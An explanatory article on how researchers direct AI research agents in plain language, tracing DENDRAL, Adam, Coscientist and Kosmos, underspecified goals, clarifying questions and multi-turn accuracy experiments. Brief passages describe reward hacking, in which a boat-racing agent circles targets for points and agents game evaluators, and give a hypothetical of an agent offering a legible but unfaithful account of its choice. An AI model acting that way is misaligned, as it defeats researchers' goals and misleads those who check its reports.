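# Natural Language as the Interface for AI-Assisted Scientific Research

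## How researchers direct AI systems in ordinary language

Natural language is the language people speak and write, such as English or Japanese, rather than programming languages or logical notation. For most of the history of computing, scientists had to instruct computers in code or a fixed set of commands. They can now write a request much as they would to a colleague, and an AI system will search the literature, write and run the analysis and, in some laboratories, operate the equipment. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in the sciences, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scientist's role in such work can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Researchers do all of this mostly in words, so much depends on how well words convey a goal to the system and how well the system's prose conveys what it did.

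These systems are built around a large language model (from here on, a model), which is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to text. A model on its own can only answer. A research agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a piece of code, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as new text. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. The tools make a large difference. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that human assessors scored the accuracy of ChemCrow, an early agent with access to common chemistry tools, at 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for OpenAI's model GPT-4.

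In a hypothetical example, a chemist is working on a Suzuki coupling, a common reaction that uses a palladium catalyst to join two carbon fragments. An agent connected to a small reaction robot runs the experiments. The chemist sets a goal: "Find conditions that give at least 80 per cent yield, using only reagents on our shelf list." The agent searches published procedures, runs twelve small reactions and replies that the best gave 84 per cent in dimethylformamide. The chemist had not thought to rule out that solvent, which is toxic and hard to remove, and writes back: "Not dimethylformamide. Stay with water and alcohols, and weigh the purified product instead of estimating yield from the chromatogram." This corrects the work and tightens the goal, because "yield" now counts only purified product. The agent runs another set and reports 76 per cent in aqueous ethanol. The chemist then asks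 for alternatives: "Set the three best conditions side by side, with yield, catalyst cost and what could go wrong on a larger scale." After comparing them, the chemist drops the 80 per cent target and chooses the cheapest.

A message and its reply make one turn, so the chemist has used three. Banning a solvent and dropping the target are examples of steering, in which a researcher chooses or changes direction while the work is under way. The chemist read only the three replies, but the stored record of the agent's run, called the trace, is much longer. It includes every message, search, line of code and instrument reading, including those from failed reactions. It may also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

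### From coded rules to English prompts

Scientists worked with reasoning programs long before they could write to them in English. DENDRAL, a Stanford project whose first prototype dates from 1965, identified unknown organic molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and the chemist must infer the structure from the fragments. *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, described a program that took a spectrum and an empirical formula and returned a list of plausible structures. Its chemical knowledge was written as explicit rules, each pairing a piece of molecular structure with the way that piece breaks up in the instrument. Computer scientists got much of this knowledge from long interviews with experts and translated it into code, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial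 Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*.

Chemists directed CONGEN, one of the DENDRAL programs, through a command language. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) includes a sample session in which a chemist starts with ten statements about a compound of formula C12H14O. One statement is that the compound contains no methyl groups. To convey this, the chemist defines a new substructure, a single carbon atom with exactly three hydrogens, names it CH3, and later enters a constraint that it must occur zero times. The other statements need similar treatment. CONGEN then lists 47 structures that satisfy all the constraints, and the chemist can add more to shorten the list. The chemist states, inspects and revises as in the invented exchange above, but also does all the translating. In return, the chemist got an unusually strong guarantee. The generator enumerated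 every structure that the constraints allowed, so a candidate could be missing only because an explicit constraint excluded it.

That guarantee required an exact formulation of every assumption, rule and procedure, and after more than a decade of work DENDRAL still covered only certain groups of compounds, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The robot scientist Adam, which a British team commissioned at the end of 2005, extended explicit formulation to the whole experimental cycle. Adam looked for the genes that code for known yeast enzymes which biologists had not yet traced to a gene. It stored each hypothesis as a statement in logic. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) gives the example `encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25')`, which means that the gene YBR166C codes for an enzyme of class 1.1.1.25. From this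 statement and a logical model of yeast metabolism, Adam derived a testable prediction that a particular nutrient should affect the growth of a strain lacking the gene. It then designed the growth experiments, ran them on its own robotics and analysed the growth curves. Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses; the team verified three by hand and found supporting evidence in the literature for six more. The formal record of the work contains more than 10,000 elements in a tree ten levels deep. People supplied yeast strains and consumables but did not converse with Adam, and to start a new line of research they had to change its logical model or its programs.

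Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built on GPT-4 in 2023, removed the need for researchers to write in a formal language. Gabriel Gomes, whose group built it, described its origins in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*. The university was planning a $50 million laboratory of shared, partly robotic equipment that scientists would operate through code, and Gomes feared that other chemists would not use it. With GPT-4, they could type in English instead.

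*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system whose central module, an instance of GPT-4, receives a plain prompt such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". The module can issue commands to search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and run experiments. In one test, the researchers supplied reagents and a liquid-handling robot and asked for two coupling reactions. Coscientist looked up the reactions, selected suitable partners, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program failed at first because it used the wrong method name for a heating device, so Coscientist consulted the device's documentation and corrected the code. Chemical analysis then found the expected product of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In another task, Coscientist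 had to locate three coloured solutions from their absorption spectra. It succeeded only after the researchers added a prompt asking it to think through how colours absorb light.

CONGEN required chemists to translate what they wanted into exact instructions. That translation still takes place, but the model now does it, and the researcher need not read the result.

The agents of 2025 and 2026 take a written brief and work much longer before anyone has to reply. Edison Scientific's Kosmos starts from a research objective and a dataset and runs for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Google's Co-Scientist generates and refines hypotheses from a goal in ordinary language. Other systems carry the work through to a finished paper. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation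 of AI Research* that The AI Scientist produced a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop, where the acceptance rate was 70 per cent. In *ScientistTwo*, Pfister (2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert and completes the whole research cycle, including simulated peer review, without further human intervention.

In a longer run, a researcher who hands over a brief and returns 12 hours later has far more to read and has had no chance to correct the system along the way. The chemist in the invented example, by contrast, could object to a solvent after 12 small reactions.

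Formal methods are still in use. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that Adam's successor, Eve, now combines language models with automated reasoning, and that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have used it to propose and test hypotheses about yeast.

### How exactly a researcher can state a goal

A goal specification defines what counts as success for the system. It may be a single sentence, a page of instructions, a scoring program or a statement in logic. These forms differ in how much they leave for the system to decide.

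The instructions in Coscientist's trials ranged from open-ended to specific. In the first experiment, Gomes recalls, the group told the robot to "draw something cute" with food colouring on a plate of small wells, and it drew a fish. The prompt was so open that nobody could have predicted the fish or called it wrong. Another prompt, "colour every other line with one colour of your choice", fixes the pattern but leaves the colour open, so anyone who looks at the plate can tell whether the robot has complied. A third task was a game in which the system had up to 20 attempts to find the reaction conditions with the highest yield, using published datasets that already contained the yield of every combination. The system was also asked to give a chemical explanation with each choice, but Boiko and colleagues measured its performance by yield alone.

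Structured briefs are more precise than a loose sentence but less precise than a numerical measure. A brief may state the objective, describe the data, list constraints and specify the form of the answer. In one Kosmos run, the researchers supplied measurements of metabolites from the brains of three groups of mice and asked which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. This brief narrows the search a great deal but contains no test of whether an explanation is right. Kosmos stops when it assesses the objective as complete, and the scientists who read the report judge the answer.

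Researchers can also tighten a brief with a code template or a rubric. The AI Scientist has one mode in which people provide a template that confines it to a specific topic, and another in which it explores without one. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a pipeline of coding agents that checks the work at each stage against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging it. A rubric is more definite than a general instruction to do good research, though someone or something still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion.

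An evaluator is a program that scores candidate results automatically, so the goal is fixed in code before the search begins. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, depends on one. When scoring is quick and easy, a system can generate and test very large numbers of candidates. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that such methods have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Testing on this scale is rarely possible in biomedicine, because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The field of research therefore limits how exact a goal can usefully be, since a biologist may have a precise question but no program that can score the answers.

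Formal statements are at the most exact end of the range. Formalisation means translating an informal statement into a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, which mathematicians use for proofs. "There are infinitely many primes" becomes "for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*", written in Lean's own notation. The computer can then check every step of a proposed proof. Adam's hypotheses were also formal statements, but logic could only derive their consequences, and testing them required experiments on yeast growth. In both cases a person has to judge whether the formal version matches the original question.

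### Three questions about transparency

Developers of research systems often describe them as transparent, explainable or traceable. Boiko and colleagues list explainability among Coscientist's merits, Mitchener and colleagues call the reasoning of Kosmos traceable, and Sparkes and colleagues credit formal records with the transparency that science requires. These descriptions run together three questions that need separate answers:

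- Is the account *legible*? A person in the field can read and understand it.
- Is it *faithful*? It is true to the process that produced the result.
- Is it *checkable*? A reader can follow each claim to its evidence and test it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the agent in the chemist's exchange explains that it chose ethanol because ethanol is cheap and safe, when it had actually copied the solvent from the first procedure its search returned. The explanation is legible but not faithful. The reported yield is still checkable, since anyone can repeat the reaction and weigh the product.

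Coscientist can give reasons for its choice of reagents, in terms of reactivity and selectivity, that a chemist can easily follow. Boiko and colleagues tallied these reasons over repeated runs and mention analyzing the model's reasoning as a potential future use. The tally does not establish that the stated reasons produced the choices. The evidence that the reactions worked came from the chromatograms and mass spectra, and does not depend on the stated reasons.

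The robot scientist Adam left an unusually faithful record, because the logical statements in it are the ones the program computed with. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, which comes from the same line of work, describes such comprehensive records as a natural by-product of how robot scientists work. The record is also checkable, but few biologists would want to read 10,000 elements of Datalog, the logic programming language it is written in.

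Adam also made an error despite its explicit record. It concluded from tests with 11 metabolites that the gene YIL033C codes for a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Knowledge from outside the record showed that the gene codes for part of a protein kinase, a regulator of metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not represent this kind of control, so Adam could not consider the alternative. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect but allow that the gene might have both functions.

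Kosmos writes reports in scientific prose and cites either a publication or the notebook of code behind each statement, so its output is readable and, in principle, checkable. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test each one without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The experts judged 79.4 per cent of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for those that combined the two into an interpretation. Three reports are a small sample, but the gap is wide. Citations also help least with interpretations, because a reader who finds both the notebook and the paper sound must still work out whether the conclusion follows from them.

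## Why a goal stated in words leaves gaps

In the invented example, the agent's first answer met every requirement the chemist had stated, but the chemist rejected it because of the solvent. The request was underspecified because several results would have satisfied it, and the chemist would have accepted only some of them. Writers on machines, contracts and conversation have tried to explain such gaps. Most wrote before anyone could usefully give a machine a goal in English, so their arguments need to be tested on language models.

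### Wiener's warning and its condition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines to magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as worded. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could meet that goal and still bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

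Wiener's best-known sentence is about machines that, once started, act too fast and too irrevocably for us to gather the facts and intervene in time. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that the "purpose put into the machine" is "the purpose which we really desire ...". An off switch is not enough if we don't know in time that we should use it. Wiener compared this situation to that of a patient who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

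Much AI-assisted research falls outside this condition. The chemist could easily correct the solvent, and even after a 12-hour run a researcher can usually discard the report and start again. The warning applies in full when an agent uses up a scarce sample, or when nobody notices that a report answers a different question from the one the researcher intended. In the second case, she could have intervened but didn't know she should, so noticing the mismatch depends heavily on what the system reports to her.

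Unlike the magic paw in the folk tales, which takes a wish literally, a model fills the gaps in an incomplete request with guesses, and many of them are good. Coscientist, for example, responded to "draw something cute" with a fish. It therefore matters where the guesses come from and when they fail.

### Goals as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, which nobody can do in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for largely the same reasons. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out the shared understanding that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

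Most of their reasons also apply to a research request. The chemist did not think of dimethylformamide. A list of every unacceptable solvent, by-product and hazard would take longer to write than the agent's reply takes to read. Some requirements, such as an "interesting" mechanism, cannot be stated in a verifiable form. A gap can also be deliberate. Parties who expect to learn more may leave a term open to renegotiate later, and a chemist who does not yet know the yields or the catalyst costs has good reason not to fix a trade-off between them.

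When one person states a goal to another, outside norms fill many of the gaps in the wording. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not take vases into account. A human mover whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, because the mover understands that the contract has implied terms and that courts, employers and the mover's own conscience will enforce them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the stated goal.

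This is an argument by analogy, and they did not test it on any system. It also predates models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing includes the facts that dimethylformamide is toxic and that chemists prefer to avoid it, so these models have some access to the general norms that the box-moving robot lacked. They have much less access to norms nobody wrote down, such as one laboratory's habits. Norms also depend on circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the mover should perhaps let the vase break.

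The economic theory also predicts that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job will draw effort away from the rest. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics per completed repair, for example, gives them a reason to recommend needless repairs. The best contract therefore sometimes rewards a good measure only weakly, or not at all. A target of "at least 80 per cent yield" can likewise draw effort away from suitability for a larger scale, which is harder to measure.

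A contract with gaps also leaves open who decides how to fill them. Economists find that this authority works best when held by the party whose unspecified decisions matter more to the result. In a long autonomous run, the agent gets this authority by default, whether or not the researcher intended it.

### How people fill the gaps

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners infer more than a speaker says. People treat conversation as cooperative and expect each other to give as much information as the conversation requires and to be truthful, relevant and clear. In Grice's example, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open.

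To draw such an inference, a listener relies on the usual meaning of the words, the expectation of cooperation, the context and some background knowledge. Grice adds that all of this must be available to both people, and that both must know or assume that it is. This is mainly where a model falls short of a colleague. A colleague may know that the product is going to a biologist who cannot tolerate traces of a toxic solvent, and the chemist knows that the colleague knows. The model may know more chemistry than either of them, but the chemist cannot tell which local facts it has. Even a well-informed listener sometimes has to guess because, as Grice acknowledges, an open-ended list of assumptions may make sense of the same remark.

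People check these guesses as they go. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding, and they call the knowledge and assumptions that two people share their common ground. After a speaker says something, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They also try to minimise their joint effort. A speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let the listener help repair it, because that takes less work than composing a perfect one. A short, incomplete request is therefore normal and efficient when the listener helps repair it.

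Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding. Face-to-face talk has six of them, including a shared physical setting and the ability to see and hear the other person. Letters and email have only the other two, which let the reader go back over a message and the writer revise it before sending. A written exchange with a model is closer to email, since the researcher cannot communicate by pointing at a flask or looking puzzled. Clark and Brennan also observe that people try to do more in a single turn when changing speakers takes more effort, which fits the long briefs that researchers write for long runs. Researchers who write such briefs don't get the small confirmations that would have exposed a misunderstanding early.

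Early chat models did little of this kind of confirming. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) simulated turns from existing dialogues and found that models clarified and acknowledged less than people did. Training on human preference data reduced such behaviour further. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real use and found that users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns, and models in 2 per cent of theirs.

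That threefold difference means less than it seems to, because human assistants in a comparison dataset also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns. Models and human assistants differed more in how often users had to correct a misunderstanding, which happened in 18 per cent of users' turns with models and 3 per cent with human assistants. The figures are rough because the datasets cover different tasks and the models are now old, but they suggest that asking where a misunderstanding is likely matters more than asking often.

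### What a clarifying question is worth

Decision theory can help an agent decide when to ask what a request means. Suppose "yield" means the chromatogram estimate with probability 0.7 and the weight of purified product with probability 0.3. A result that fits the intended reading has a value of 10, and any other result has a value of 0. An agent that acts without asking should choose the likelier reading, which gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. An agent that asks first and gets a reliable answer always reaches 10, or 9 after subtracting 1 for the researcher's time. The answer adds 10 − 7 = 3, so asking is better as long as the amount subtracted for the researcher's time is less than 3.

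Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let *V*(*b*) be the average value of the best action under the agent's present belief *b*. For each possible answer *y*, the agent works out its new belief *b<sub>y</sub>* and the value of the best action under that belief. A question *q* is then worth

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*),

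where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the answer. The agent asks the question with the largest VoI minus cost, and acts once no question comes out above zero. With two readings, this makes a reliable answer worth the probability of the less likely reading times the value at stake. If the agent is 95 per cent sure and the stake is 10, the answer is worth only 0.5, and a question that costs 1 is a waste. If the stake is 100, the same doubt makes the answer worth 5. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 per cent sure" cannot take account of this difference.

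Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks is scientific research. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives the chromatogram reading a probability of 0.99 will value the question at 0.1 and will not ask, even if its confidence is misplaced. The calculation helps only with doubts the agent already has, so it would not have caught the chemist's solvent problem, which neither side had considered.

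The simple calculation also assumes the agent gets only one attempt. If the researcher can look at the result and correct it, acting first may be better. With the same two readings, the averages are as follows.

| What happens | Average value |
|---|---|
| The agent asks first | 9 |
| The agent acts; the researcher corrects every wrong reading, at a cost of 2 | 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 |
| The agent acts; the researcher corrects every wrong reading, at a cost of 5 | 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
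| The agent acts; the researcher notices only half of the wrong readings and corrects those, at a cost of 2 | 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 8.2 |

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that considers possible corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. When corrections took little effort, the agent often concluded that asking first would bring no benefit. In a household planning task that did not rely on later corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models handled the choice worse and asked less as their reasoning effort increased. Models played the users in these tests. A real researcher may overlook a wrong reading, and the last row of the table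 shows that this can reverse the advantage of acting first. For example, a wrong definition of yield is harder to spot in a reply than a banned solvent, because the reported number looks the same.

Corrections also lose value as work proceeds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. On one benchmark of short tasks with software tools, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 0.40 when information about the goal was never supplied. Supplying it 10 per cent of the way through raised the chance to 0.78. The chance was 0.50 if the information arrived at 30 per cent and 0.39 at 70 per cent, which was no better than never supplying it. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, kept some of its value until about halfway.

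Gulati and colleagues let models decide whether to ask clarifying questions during simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, and its first question came, on average, 50 per cent of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These percentages may not carry over to a 12-hour research run, because the models date from 2025 and the tasks took only 6 to 20 actions. Questions should still become less useful the later they come, since work based on a mistaken goal is mostly lost.

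### When the researcher has not decided

All of these calculations assume that the researcher knows the answer. Suppose instead that she has not yet decided which kind of yield matters and replies more or less at random. An agent that recognises this learns nothing, acts on its original guess and ends with 7 − 1 = 6, which is worse than not asking. An agent that trusts the reply is right half the time and ends with 5 − 1 = 4. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that the information has no positive value if the answer does not change the agent's belief, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

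*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies users who do not yet know exactly what they want. In one example, a user asks for a personal essay, dislikes the neutral draft and asks for "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, but the user does not know. The user realises that the essay should be revealing but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The paper represents a user's wishes as a tree that runs from broad to specific. Users can state only the wishes they have already discovered. They discover another when the system produces something that satisfies it or names it directly, so offering a concrete option may work when an open question fails.

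In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a version of Llama instructed to help users discover what they wanted did worse than the same model without the instruction. It mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. Qwen, given the same instruction, offered concrete options and improved. These results partly reflect the design, because the researchers built the simulated users to be unable to express wishes they had not yet discovered. A trial with 75 people gives more independent support, although it involved writing tasks rather than science. Participants were more satisfied with a model trained to offer options, and they finished sooner.

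The case for showing results first may be stronger in science, because what a researcher wants can depend on facts that nobody has yet. Nobody could have drawn out the chemist's preference for the cheapest conditions beforehand, because the trade-off behind it was still unknown. The chemist also abandoned the 80 per cent target. The tree of wishes does not allow for this, because Kim and colleagues assume that a wish stays once it is discovered. They also acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over what a user comes to want when she starts with no direction. An agent can exert this influence by choosing which three options to display and leaving out the others. Interface researchers use the term "gulf of envisioning" for a related difficulty, that of picturing what to ask a model for and what it might produce.

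### Whether formal notation closes the gap

A researcher could avoid the ambiguity of English by writing the goal in code or logic. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued that formal notation is worth the trouble because its few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought the naturalness people see in their native tongue is largely the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

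Dijkstra also doubted that English would save anyone work. The choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided between person and machine, because communicating across the interface is also work. A badly chosen interface can add work for both. He cited the history of mathematics, which in his account stagnated while it remained verbal and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole introduced symbolic notation. He suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as hard to use as to make.

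The last of these claims is less convincing now that chemists with no interest in coding can run reactions by typing a sentence. The argument about labour is stronger, because the time saved on writing code can go into reading long reports, spotting wrong guesses and restating the request. The history is too brief to prove much, as it does not separate the effect of symbols from other causes. Grice, who takes neither side in the dispute between formalists and their critics, reports the critics' reply that people recognise many arguments in ordinary language as valid without formalising them.

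A more serious difficulty for Dijkstra's side is that formal rules can reject a badly formed statement but cannot detect that a well-formed one expresses the wrong goal. Dijkstra conceded this when he described the machine behind a programming language as still able to carry out nonsensical instructions. Two examples show the problem arising without any ambiguous English. Wiener's was a war game in which the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, so a machine trained on it could win on points at the cost of national survival. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a real case, in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and the system circled the targets to collect points without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

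Writing the goal as code or logic therefore moves the gap to the translation, where the formal version may differ from what the person meant. A CONGEN user who entered the methyl constraint as "at least zero" instead of "exactly zero" would have received a complete and exact list of structures for the wrong problem. The same step fails when agents learn to game an evaluator, or when a formal statement misses the intended mathematical problem. Formalizing the goal still helps, because a person can inspect it before the work begins. When the goal is in prose, the model settles the open points during the run, perhaps differently each time, and its choices may be visible only in the trace.

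### A scientific language between English and code

As a compromise, the particle physicists Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science* that scientists and agents share a domain-specific language, a small formal language restricted to the concepts of one field. They describe it as a contract between human understanding and machine execution, and as a record of purpose and accountability. Their group at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing has built a prototype, Dr. Sai, around one such language, SaiScript. A physicist describes an analysis in natural or semi-formal language. Agents turn the description into a workflow of simulation, reconstruction and statistical inference, and record each decision. The agents communicate with one another through shared representations of the physics instead of improvised code.

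A restricted language could expose some gaps before any work starts. Suppose a physicist asks for collisions that produced two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. In English the request can end there, but a domain-specific language can be designed so that the request won't run until someone supplies a minimum momentum for each muon. This works only for omissions that the language's designers foresaw. A chemistry language would have caught the dimethylformamide only if it had a compulsory field for excluded solvents.

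So far, the proposal consists of an argument and a prototype. Li and colleagues report no error rates and no comparison with instructions in plain English. Their scheme also still has to translate the physicist's description into SaiScript, and it relies on a person to check the outcome. Dijkstra objected to this sort of check in an earlier note about programming languages that borrow familiar notation and words. He argued that the familiar terms will mislead a reader who understands the problem but not programming, and that such a reader will probably be satisfied once he recognises the problem. A physicist who reads "isolated muon" in a script may assume her own group's definition of isolation, while the software applies another.

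## Experiments on requests given piece by piece

Researchers rarely put everything they want into one message. The chemist in the invented example ruled out a solvent only after seeing the first results. To measure how much this hurts a model's performance, experimenters use tasks with known answers and compare the model's results when it gets all the information at once with its results when it gets the same information over several turns.

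### How the main experiment works

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) takes existing test instructions that contain everything a model needs and splits each one into pieces. A model proposed the splits, and people reviewed and edited them. In an arithmetic example from the paper's first version, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 an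 hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will get three hours and must later correct that answer.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. If the model under test asks about a missing detail, the simulated user can reply with the relevant piece. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. The software scores every answer the model attempts, and the conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best attempt counts, which favours the piecemeal condition because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has a single try.

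In a control condition, the model received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95 per cent of those for the original instruction, so splitting and rewording it had lost little information.

The tests covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, with scores falling by an average of 39 per cent compared with those for the whole instruction. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores.

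### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that it succeeds less consistently. Laban and colleagues use the repeated runs to distinguish the two. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which shows how well it does in its best runs. They define unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which shows how far apart its good and bad runs are.

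| Condition | Scores in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| In pieces | 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 85, 90, 90 | 62 | 90 | 90 − 30 = 60 |

The average drops by 26 points, although the best runs are almost as good as before. The real results were similar, with aptitude falling by about 15 per cent and unreliability rising by about 112 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, had 90th and 10th percentile scores of 83 and 70 when it received the whole instruction at once, and 71 and 20 when it received the instruction in pieces.

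The measures account for part of this contrast. Four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, so each run gets 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in five, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Even a large loss of accuracy on these tasks therefore appears almost entirely as unreliability. The result still matters to a researcher, who normally sees one run and cannot tell whether it was a good one.

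Laban and colleagues trace the failures to four behaviors. Models offer full answers too early, guessing the missing details. They rely too much on their earlier answers, even wrong ones. They give too much weight to the first and last turns compared with the middle ones. Finally, they write long replies containing further assumptions, which they may later mistake for the user's requirements. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their replies were a third longer.

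Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the model that the conversation would be incomplete at first raised scores by about 1 per cent. Removing most of the randomness from the model's output still left an unreliability of about 30 points. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn improved scores by 15 to 20 per cent but did not restore them to the level of a single message. Using fewer, larger pieces did not solve the problem either: in a smaller test with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points to 49 when the researchers split each instruction in two.

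Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model gather all their requirements into one instruction, then start a new conversation with that instruction. In research, this also lets the scientist read and correct the instruction before the work starts again.

### Repeats on newer models

The 15 models in the original experiment date from early 2025 or before. Laban later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

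Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 of the original tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the request came in a single message and 55.4 per cent when it came in pieces. This is again a relative fall of about 40 per cent, but it is only loosely comparable with the 2025 result because Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, which is stricter, and include some small, older models. The three models below are from 2026.

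| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 97 → 88 |
| Arithmetic | 95 → 77 | 97 → 73 | 95 → 65 |
| Database queries | 94 → 43 | 99 → 42 | 94 → 42 |
| Calls to software tools | 87 → 41 | 98 → 38 | 95 → 51 |

(Accuracy in per cent, single message → in pieces.)

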